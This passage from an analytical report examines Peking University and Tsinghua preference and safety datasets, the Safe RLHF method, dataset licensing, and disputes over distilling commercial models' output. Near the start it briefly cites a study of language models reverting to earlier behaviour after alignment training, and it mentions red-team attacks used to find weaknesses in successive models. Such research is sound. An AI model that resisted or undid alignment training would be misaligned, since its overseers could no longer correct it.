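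The Peking University team has received its highest honours for other research as well as for datasets. InterMT, its dataset of preferences in conversations with images, was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025, a distinction for the top 2.6%. The team's oral presentation at NeurIPS 2024 was for a method, Aligner. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a study of how models drift back towards their earlier behaviour after alignment training, won a best-paper award at ACL 2025.

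### How the Peking University papers build on one another

Two papers used the BeaverTails labels. Ji and colleagues say the dataset was inspired by a "sibling project" on Safe RLHF, the team's training method. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presented the method in full three months after BeaverTails came out, and was published at ICLR 2024, another leading machine learning conference. Seven of its eight authors had also worked on BeaverTails. Both papers list several equal first authors, so five people could claim a first authorship from the two projects.

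Safe RLHF trains a language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. It combines the outputs of the reward model R and the cost model C:

score = R(answer) − λ·C(answer)

The weight λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.2, the dangerous answer scores 2.6 and the safe one 1.2. With λ at 1, they score 1 and 2, so training favors the safe answer. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable weight.

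The method works only if a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. BeaverTails was one of the few public datasets with the labels to train such a cost model, so each project made the other more useful. Dai and colleagues trained three successive Beaver models and collected new labels for each round. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find questions it still answered badly. On the team's own test questions, human labellers judged 53.08% of the original Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third Beaver's.

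The first round evidently used the same data as the BeaverTails experiments, since both papers report the same accuracy for the reward model and the same accuracy for the cost model's safety judgements. The cost model's 95.62% already looked suspiciously high, and the cost models in the second and third rounds matched only 84.54% and 85.88% of the safety labels. The later answers may have been harder to judge, but the drop adds to the doubt about the first round. Any problem with the first-round labels would affect both papers.

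The papers also differ on how consistent the labels were. Dai and colleagues report that labellers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they ranked the two separately, but only 61.65% when they gave a single ranking for both. They present this as an advantage of dual preference, but Ji and colleagues report agreement rates for separate rankings in the full BeaverTails dataset that are about the same as the single-ranking figure.

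Later papers reused the team's work in different ways:

| Paper | Venue | Earlier work it used | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | ICLR 2024 | BeaverTails' labelling scheme and, apparently, its first labels | Labels for two more rounds |
| Aligner | NeurIPS 2024 | Beta version of PKU-SafeRLHF for training; BeaverTails and a Beaver model for testing | 50,000 answers with corrections |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | ACL 2025 | BeaverTails' labelling scheme; Safe RLHF for training | 265,000 labelled answers |

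In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite a larger model's answers. The small model first learned to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. The larger model needs no further training, so the method also works with models such as GPT-4 that outsiders can use but not modify.

Existing preference data was not enough for the Aligner project. All the answers in the beta version of PKU-SafeRLHF came from Alpaca-7B, so the team collected answers from a wider range of models. GPT-4, a Llama 2 chat model and human annotators then corrected them. Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that the seven-billion-parameter Aligner raised helpfulness by 68.9% on average. That figure matches the average gain on two tests of ordinary conversation. The gain was 21.9% on BeaverTails and another set of harmful questions.

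PKU-SafeRLHF version 1.0 reused the design of BeaverTails but not its labels. The team's image and video datasets also reused the design, but people had to judge new material for them. The team carried over mostly a labelling scheme, training code and experience with annotators. These probably made each new dataset easier to produce, but the team still had to pay for its labels.

### The Tsinghua series

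Tsinghua's group reused more of its own material. UltraFeedback drew prompts from the group's UltraChat and answers from its UltraLM. It also drew on FalseQA, which UltraFeedback co-authors Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun had helped create.

The group presented UltraRM, UltraCM and the improved UltraLM in the UltraFeedback paper, though it could have split this work into more papers. Releasing the models gave other researchers more reasons to cite the paper.

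Cui and colleagues planned to extend their work to longer conversations, complex reasoning, coding and safety. In 2024, the group carried out part of that plan with UltraInteract, a collection of preference data for reasoning tasks that addressed UltraLM's weakness in mathematics and coding.

Zephyr, the best-known model trained on UltraFeedback, came from Hugging Face rather than Tsinghua. A group that releases its data early gives competitors a chance to produce the more impressive result. But Zephyr's success also made the dataset famous, which a model trained only at Tsinghua might not have done.

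### Whether datasets attract more citations

There is no good evidence that dataset papers attract more citations than method papers on average, and one careful study suggests the opposite. In *Standing on Shoulders or Feet*, Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021) studied a software engineering conference that has had a track for data papers since 2013. They read the papers that cited each dataset to see which researchers had used the data and which had only mentioned it.

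Other studies had used 65% of the datasets, but a few datasets accounted for much of the use. The data papers drew fewer citations in total than the conference's other papers. Many of the actual uses came from the teams that had made the data. Peking University's team has likewise trained and tested on its own datasets.

Citations are also very unequal in neuromorphic computing, the design of sensors and processors modelled on the brain. *LAND* (2026) finds that most papers in the field cite only a small part of the available datasets.

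The evidence from language processing research is slightly more favorable. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (2020) covers about 27,000 papers, about 56% of which had ten or more citations. Papers from shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same problem and data, had more citations on average than papers from conferences below the top tier. But the shared-task papers include those by competitors, many of which describe methods, so the higher average can't be attributed to publishing data alone.

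None of these studies covers preference datasets, but they suggest that a dataset brings a large reward if it becomes a standard and little otherwise. The chance of becoming one was probably higher than usual in 2023, when few open preference datasets existed and many small groups had just gained a cheap way to train on them. A similar dataset released today would have to compete with dozens of others.

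### What the authors say about their motives

Both groups say they wanted to help open research. Cui and colleagues write that they undertook their project because developers of open models were "urgently in need" of a large, general preference dataset. They also hoped to narrow the gap between open and private models. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that companies have larger preference datasets than PKU-SafeRLHF, and present open access as its advantage.

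What the authors released fits this description of their work, though they have an obvious reason to describe it this way. The Tsinghua group released its reward model and critique model along with the data, and the Peking University team released its training code and the data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF.

The papers also show that the Peking University team had a more practical motive, as it needed the labels for its own method. This seems to be common. In a survey of 108 people who had made or used software engineering datasets, Kotti and colleagues found that authors tend to collect data while doing other research. Once a team has paid for labels, publishing them costs little more and can lead to a second paper.

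No author lists conference papers and citations as a reason for the work, though we can safely infer that motive for almost any academic project. It can't explain why these groups chose datasets over other publishable work.

Partner companies may have had commercial interests. One of the UltraFeedback paper's five corresponding authors worked at Ping An Technology. ModelBest, another partner, builds small models that run on phones and other devices, so a public dataset that improves small models could help its business. An employee of Infinigence-AI, a start-up that provides computing for AI, co-wrote the PKU-SafeRLHF paper. However, none of the papers describes a commercial purpose, and the companies could have kept the data private to gain an advantage over competitors.

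Two state funding programmes, the National Key R&D Program and the National Natural Science Foundation, also paid for some of the work on UltraFeedback. The paper's acknowledgement of this funding does not show that the government asked for an open dataset.

Limited computing power is also a plausible motive. A university group can't train a model that rivals the largest companies' models, but it can make data that bigger developers might use. Ji and colleagues chose small models to generate the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, partly so that other academics could train those models on one machine. That explains the dataset's design better than it explains the decision to make a dataset.

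The estimated costs also count against a simple version of this argument, because human labels were not a cheap substitute for computing. At the earlier rental price of $1.75 per processor-hour, the BeaverTails wages would have paid for an eight-processor machine for about a year and a half. Dai and colleagues call the financial costs of their work "substantial". The argument works better for UltraFeedback, whose GPT-4 bill would have paid for the same machine for only about ten weeks.

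### Why these rewards might matter more in China

Conference papers and citations help to explain why university groups publish datasets, but not why Chinese groups in particular would specialise in them. Western researchers can earn the same rewards and have responded to them, since American organisations produce most open safety datasets. Companies such as Anthropic and Nvidia have also released preference data, although they depend much less on academic credit.

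The federation's list might make the rewards stronger in China, where a class A paper can count directly in a formal assessment. But a paper on a new algorithm counts just as much, so the list gives researchers a reason to aim for these conferences, not a reason to choose datasets. The list also applies across the country, yet two groups made or helped to make 10 of the 13 Chinese university datasets named earlier, which suggests that the choices of a few research leaders mattered more than any national rule.

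Those leaders had advantages that many academics lack. Peking University's team could hire dozens of full-time labellers and already had a method that needed two kinds of label. Tsinghua's group had its own prompts, chat models and industrial partners. An American group with similar resources could have done the same, and the Allen Institute for AI has built a comparable series of open datasets and models.

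A direct test would compare the Chinese share of dataset papers with the Chinese share of method papers at the same conference. If the shares were about equal, the many Chinese datasets would simply reflect the large amount of Chinese AI research. NeurIPS did not break down submissions by country in either of its reviews of the 2025 datasets track, so its published figures don't allow this comparison.

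## Licences, terms of use and distillation

The Tsinghua group released UltraFeedback under the MIT licence, a software licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the material. But a group can license only the rights it holds, and most of the text in UltraFeedback came from other people or from models whose makers restrict how customers use the output. Peking University released its datasets under a licence that rules out commercial use, but they contain text from similar sources. There is no public sign that OpenAI, Meta or Google has taken action over any of the three datasets. American law would make it hard for them to stop people who merely downloaded the data, but the universities' position is less certain.

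### One row of UltraFeedback

Suppose a row has a prompt from ShareGPT and answers from GPT-4, Bard, a Llama 2 chat model and one other model. If all 17 models had an equal chance in the draw, about 1,000 of the 63,967 rows have GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 together. Several parties have some claim on such a row:

| Part of the row | Where it came from | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A ChatGPT user who shared a conversation | The user owned it and gave no clear permission for reuse |
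| GPT-4's answer | OpenAI | No use in developing models that compete with OpenAI |
| Llama 2's answer | A Meta model | No use in improving other language models, apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives |
| Bard's answer | Google | A similar ban to OpenAI's in Google's 2024 terms for a different service |
| Scores and critiques | GPT-4 | Same as for GPT-4's answer |
| The row as a whole | Tsinghua group | MIT licence: almost any use |

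By the same calculation, about 86% of rows contain at least one answer from an OpenAI model, a Google model or one of the three Llama 2 chat models. GPT-4 supplied the scores for every row.

### Prompts from shared chats

Just under a third of UltraFeedback's prompts came from ShareGPT, a website and browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations through a link. Someone who posted a link to show friends a conversation did not clearly agree to let strangers train models on it or sell it under an MIT licence.

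OpenAI could not have given that permission either, because under its terms of 14 March 2023, users owned whatever they typed (OpenAI, 2023). Cui and colleagues collected new answers to the prompts, so ChatGPT's replies in the shared chats are not at issue.

The prompts are therefore the part of each row most likely to be protected by copyright, and the part with the weakest permission for reuse. A request such as "Translate this into French" is too short for copyright, but a letter pasted below it may be long enough, and may belong to someone else. UltraFeedback's prompts average roughly 140 words, so many of them contain more than a quick question. Some users may also have included names, health problems or details of their work. Taking down the original link doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

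A cautious developer can drop the ShareGPT prompts and still have about 44,000 left. Some doubts would remain, because language models wrote or rewrote about 20,000 of those.

### OpenAI's ban on competing models

OpenAI's March 2023 terms barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". On 28 August 2023, the company issued separate *Business terms* (2023) for businesses and developers who use its models through their own software, and these repeated the ban. UltraFeedback came out in October, so the group could have sent its requests to GPT-4 under either version or both.

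Neither version prohibits publishing output as such, and the March terms expressly allowed customers to publish or sell it if they followed the other rules. But a preference dataset has few uses apart from training models.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lawyers and machine learning researchers audited the licences of 1,858 datasets, about 12% of which had labels from OpenAI's models. The paper gives two views of a group that publishes such a dataset. One is that the group isn't competing with OpenAI, and the other is that it can easily foresee that someone else will use the data to build a competitor.

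The Tsinghua group itself also trained models on the data, including the chat model UltraLM, which it tested directly against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's terms did not define "compete". UltraLM competed if the word means doing the same job, but hardly did if it means taking customers, since it was a free research model with 13 billion parameters.

The August terms made an exception for models that mainly classify or organize data, provided that the customer does not distribute or sell them. A reward model arguably qualifies, since it only scores answers. But the exception would not have covered UltraRM, because the Tsinghua group released it to the public. A company that kept its own reward model private would have a better case, though using the model to train a chatbot could undermine it.

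OpenAI kept the ban in its later services agreement, with an exception for certain permitted uses, and its *Business terms* still included it in June 2026.

To remove GPT-4's output from UltraFeedback, a developer would have to replace GPT-4's scores as well as delete its answers. This need not make the data much worse, since Lambert and colleagues got almost equally good results with an open model as the judge.

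### Llama 2 and Bard

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the American legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2024) compare the terms of eight AI developers. Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 went further than OpenAI's terms. It banned using Llama 2's output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives, whether or not that model competed with Meta's.

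About 45,000 of UltraFeedback's answers probably come from the three Llama 2 chat models. The licence's exception for Llama 2 derivatives covers UltraRM. On a literal reading, it doesn't cover UltraLM, which descends from the first LLaMA, or Zephyr, which descends from Mistral 7B. Whether Llama 2's answer was the preferred or rejected one in a pair makes no difference, because preference training uses both.

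Henderson and Lemley note that Meta lifted the ban in the Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name. The new licence did not change the terms for text that Llama 2 had already produced.

Google's rules in 2023 are harder to establish. Henderson and Lemley quote a clause from May 2024 that bans competing models and covers the Gemini service for software developers. UltraFeedback's answers came from Bard, an earlier chatbot, so the clause is better evidence of Google's later policy than of the rules for those answers.

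According to Mahari and colleagues, a prominent researcher left Google over concerns that it had trained Bard on OpenAI's output. Google denied having done so. If the accusation was true, Bard's answers in UltraFeedback were also influenced by ChatGPT.

### Who has to follow the terms

OpenAI could try to enforce its restrictions through contract or copyright. A contract binds only the people who agree to it. A researcher who opens an OpenAI account to collect scores from GPT-4 has accepted OpenAI's terms, but an engineer who downloads those scores after the researcher posts them online has not. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the restrictions do not bind people who get the output from someone else, even if they use it to train a direct competitor.

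Eric Hartford reaches the same conclusion in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* and adds that customers own their output, so they can release it under a licence such as MIT. Hartford has an interest in the question because he made WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, which generated 14% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Many people who download UltraFeedback have their own OpenAI accounts, which complicates the argument. The March ban referred to "output from the Services", and OpenAI could argue that this includes output another customer requested. That reading is harder to defend under the August terms, which define output as what the customer and its users receive in response to their own requests.

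Copyright would be more powerful than OpenAI's terms of use because it also applies to people who never agreed to them. But American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office confirmed in March 2023 that it would apply this rule to AI-generated material. OpenAI therefore probably has no copyright in GPT-4's scores. It also transferred any rights it did have to the customer, although its March 2023 terms made the transfer depend on the customer following those terms.

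Other countries may differ. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an AI-generated image but gave it to the person who wrote the prompts. That reasoning would help the Tsinghua group more than OpenAI.

### Whether the contract itself holds up

OpenAI's terms might not be enforceable even against the account holder. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create an equivalent right, a rule called preemption. American courts disagree about how it applies to contracts:

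| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) | A software buyer broke the terms that came in the box | The contract stood, because it bound only the two parties |
| Genius v. Google (2022) | A lyrics site accused Google of copying its transcriptions against its terms | The claim failed, because the site was trying to control copying of lyrics it did not own |
| X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024) | A data company collected and sold public posts from X | The claims failed, because they would have given X a private version of copyright |

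Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost the same as the Genius case, because OpenAI, like the lyrics site, would be using its terms to control text in which it has no copyright. They also think bans on competing models are among the terms least likely to be enforced, partly because courts are wary of contracts that suppress competition.

Their policy argument is that AI companies apply a double standard. The companies train on billions of web pages, often without permission, and defend this as fair use, an exception in American copyright law, yet they try to stop others from learning from their models' output.

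OpenAI also has good arguments. Most American courts accept a website's terms as a contract if the site displays them clearly, and many follow the ProCD decision. Even courts that apply preemption strictly are less likely to override a contract that includes a promise to pay, and developers pay for each request to GPT-4. Mahari and colleagues add that a company might bring other claims, such as unfair competition.

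Someone who only downloaded UltraFeedback has a strong defence against a claim by OpenAI. The OpenAI account holder has a weaker one, and the outcome could depend on which court heard the case. If the account holder was in Beijing, OpenAI would also need a court that could enforce a judgment there.

### Peking University's non-commercial licence

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF both use the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which requires users to credit the creators and allows copying only for purposes that are not mainly commercial.

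Ji and colleagues took the BeaverTails questions from Anthropic's data, which has an MIT licence, and Tsinghua's Safety-Prompts, which has the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences allow people to adapt the material and release the result on stricter terms, as long as they keep the original notices. A company that wants only the questions can still get them from the original sources and use them commercially.

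The answers in BeaverTails all came from Alpaca-7B. That model was built on Meta's first LLaMA, which was licensed only for non-commercial research, and was trained on text from an OpenAI model. A developer who chooses BeaverTails over UltraFeedback because people labelled it therefore still gets answers linked to OpenAI, though less directly than UltraFeedback is.

PKU-SafeRLHF has more links to models with restrictive terms. GPT-4 suggested labels for it, and models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3 generated answers. Llama 2's licence barred using its outputs to improve other language models, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Ji and colleagues trained models on the data, including one built on the first LLaMA, which the exception did not cover. Meta lifted the restriction for Llama 3.1 about six weeks after the dataset came out.

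### What "non-commercial" means for a trained model

The licence clearly covers copies of the dataset. It is much less clear whether it also covers a model that someone has trained on the data. Three cases show the difference:

- A university trains a content filter on BeaverTails and releases it free for research. This fits the licence.
- A company downloads BeaverTails to train a filter for its paid chatbot. This is the clearest conflict, because the company copied the data for a commercial purpose.
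- A company downloads the university's free filter and puts it in a paid product. The company never copied the dataset, so the answer depends on whether the filter itself counts as an adaptation of the data.

Creative Commons wrote its licences for works such as texts and photographs. Mahari and colleagues describe the law as unsettled on whether model weights are a derivative of their training data.

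Fair use is probably a weaker defence for training on preference and safety data than for training on ordinary web pages. A developer who trains a model on a news article can argue that the purpose has changed, because the journalist wrote it to inform readers. That argument is harder to make for BeaverTails, which Peking University made for training models. The European Union has no general fair use exception and gives the makers of databases a right separate from copyright.

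Peking University's copyright claim is probably stronger than OpenAI's, because people chose the questions and judged and ranked the answers, so the dataset has human authors. Its copyright may still be thin, because a single "safe" label contains little creative expression and a machine wrote the answers.

The practical effect of BeaverTails' non-commercial licence is uncertain. Microsoft cites the dataset among the training data for its Phi-3 models, yet it released the models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Microsoft may have obtained separate permission, or decided that the restriction does not extend to model weights.

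### Licences that go missing

Developers often lose track of licence restrictions. In an audit, Mahari and colleagues compared the licences dataset makers had chosen with those shown on three websites that list datasets, and found that about 70% of the entries showed no licence. On Hugging Face, 66% of the entries were in a different licence category from the one the audit assigned.

Most of the 66% figure reflects missing information rather than mislabelling. According to the audit's detailed results, 894 of the roughly 1,200 mismatches on Hugging Face are datasets with a licence that the site did not show. A more serious problem is that Hugging Face listed 113 of the 352 datasets that the audit classed as non-commercial, almost a third, as open to commercial use. The auditors attribute this to people often mistaking a project's code licence for its data licence.

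The auditors made the debatable choice to treat OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, though they acknowledged that the terms are a contract and may not bind third parties. By that standard, UltraFeedback would also count as non-commercial, whatever licence its makers gave it. Some of the 113 datasets may be similar cases, where the site correctly reported the makers' licence but the auditors disagreed with it.

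Restrictions became more common as developers began to generate data with commercial models. In the audit, 61% of the datasets from 2023 were limited to non-commercial or academic use, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years.

Later projects have dealt with UltraFeedback's origins in different ways. Hugging Face released Zephyr under the MIT licence, apparently treating the dataset's own licence as sufficient. The Allen Institute's preference data for Tulu 3, which reuses UltraFeedback's prompts, comes with a notice that it contains output from other companies' models and that separate terms apply to that output. Developers can at least learn from the notice that their use of the data may be restricted, although it doesn't settle whether they may use it.

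### Access from China

OpenAI's March 2023 terms allowed customers to use its services only in places it supported, which did not include mainland China. The rule depended on a user's location, not nationality, so a Chinese researcher could use GPT-4 in Illinois, where one of UltraFeedback's lead authors had an affiliation, but not in Beijing. Microsoft also sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud service, under its own terms.

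For some time OpenAI did little to block developers in China, who could reach its models through foreign servers or resellers. In June 2024, it warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. By then, both university groups had finished using GPT-4 for these datasets.

If either group used GPT-4 from Beijing in breach of the terms, OpenAI could have closed the account. The breach would not affect anyone else's right to use the data.

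### The distillation dispute of 2025 and 2026

Distillation became a political issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. In April, the US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party made the same accusation in a report on DeepSeek.

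DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models, but had not deliberately added such text.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to get around its restrictions. The same month, Anthropic, which does not offer its Claude models in China, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The evidence comes mainly from the American companies' own account records, which outsiders cannot check.

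According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against set criteria. UltraFeedback, from a Tsinghua group, used GPT-4 in much the same way in 2023. OpenAI's ban makes no exception for universities or for people who publish their results, and an open dataset can help more competitors than a private one.

The cases otherwise differ greatly. UltraFeedback took roughly 512,000 requests, about 3% of the number Anthropic reported. Cui and colleagues named GPT-4 as the labeller in their abstract and released the scores, so OpenAI could see what they had done. The companies Anthropic accused kept their data private and allegedly disguised who they were. If they used fake accounts, Anthropic would have a complaint about deception even if it can't control how Claude's output is used.

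The two are also easy to confuse because the word "distillation" is used for both, as well as for Hugging Face's and the Allen Institute's use of GPT-4's judgements. A charge of distillation alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone broke a contract or hid what they were doing.

### Whether anyone has acted over UltraFeedback

No lawsuit or takedown demand over UltraFeedback has become public, and the dataset remains available under its MIT licence. Henderson and Lemley cite it among the datasets researchers have made with the help of other models. When they published their paper in December 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had gone to court to enforce terms like these; the companies had only suspended some accounts.

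Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights of its first LLaMA model without permission, but gave up as copies spread and some recipients objected. UltraFeedback has spread just as widely, in several versions, so a similar attempt to remove copies would probably come too late.

OpenAI's March 2023 terms stated that it did not give up any rights by failing to act at once, so its silence does not amount to permission. The terms also required customers to take most disputes to arbitration, but let OpenAI ask a court to stop unauthorized use of its services.
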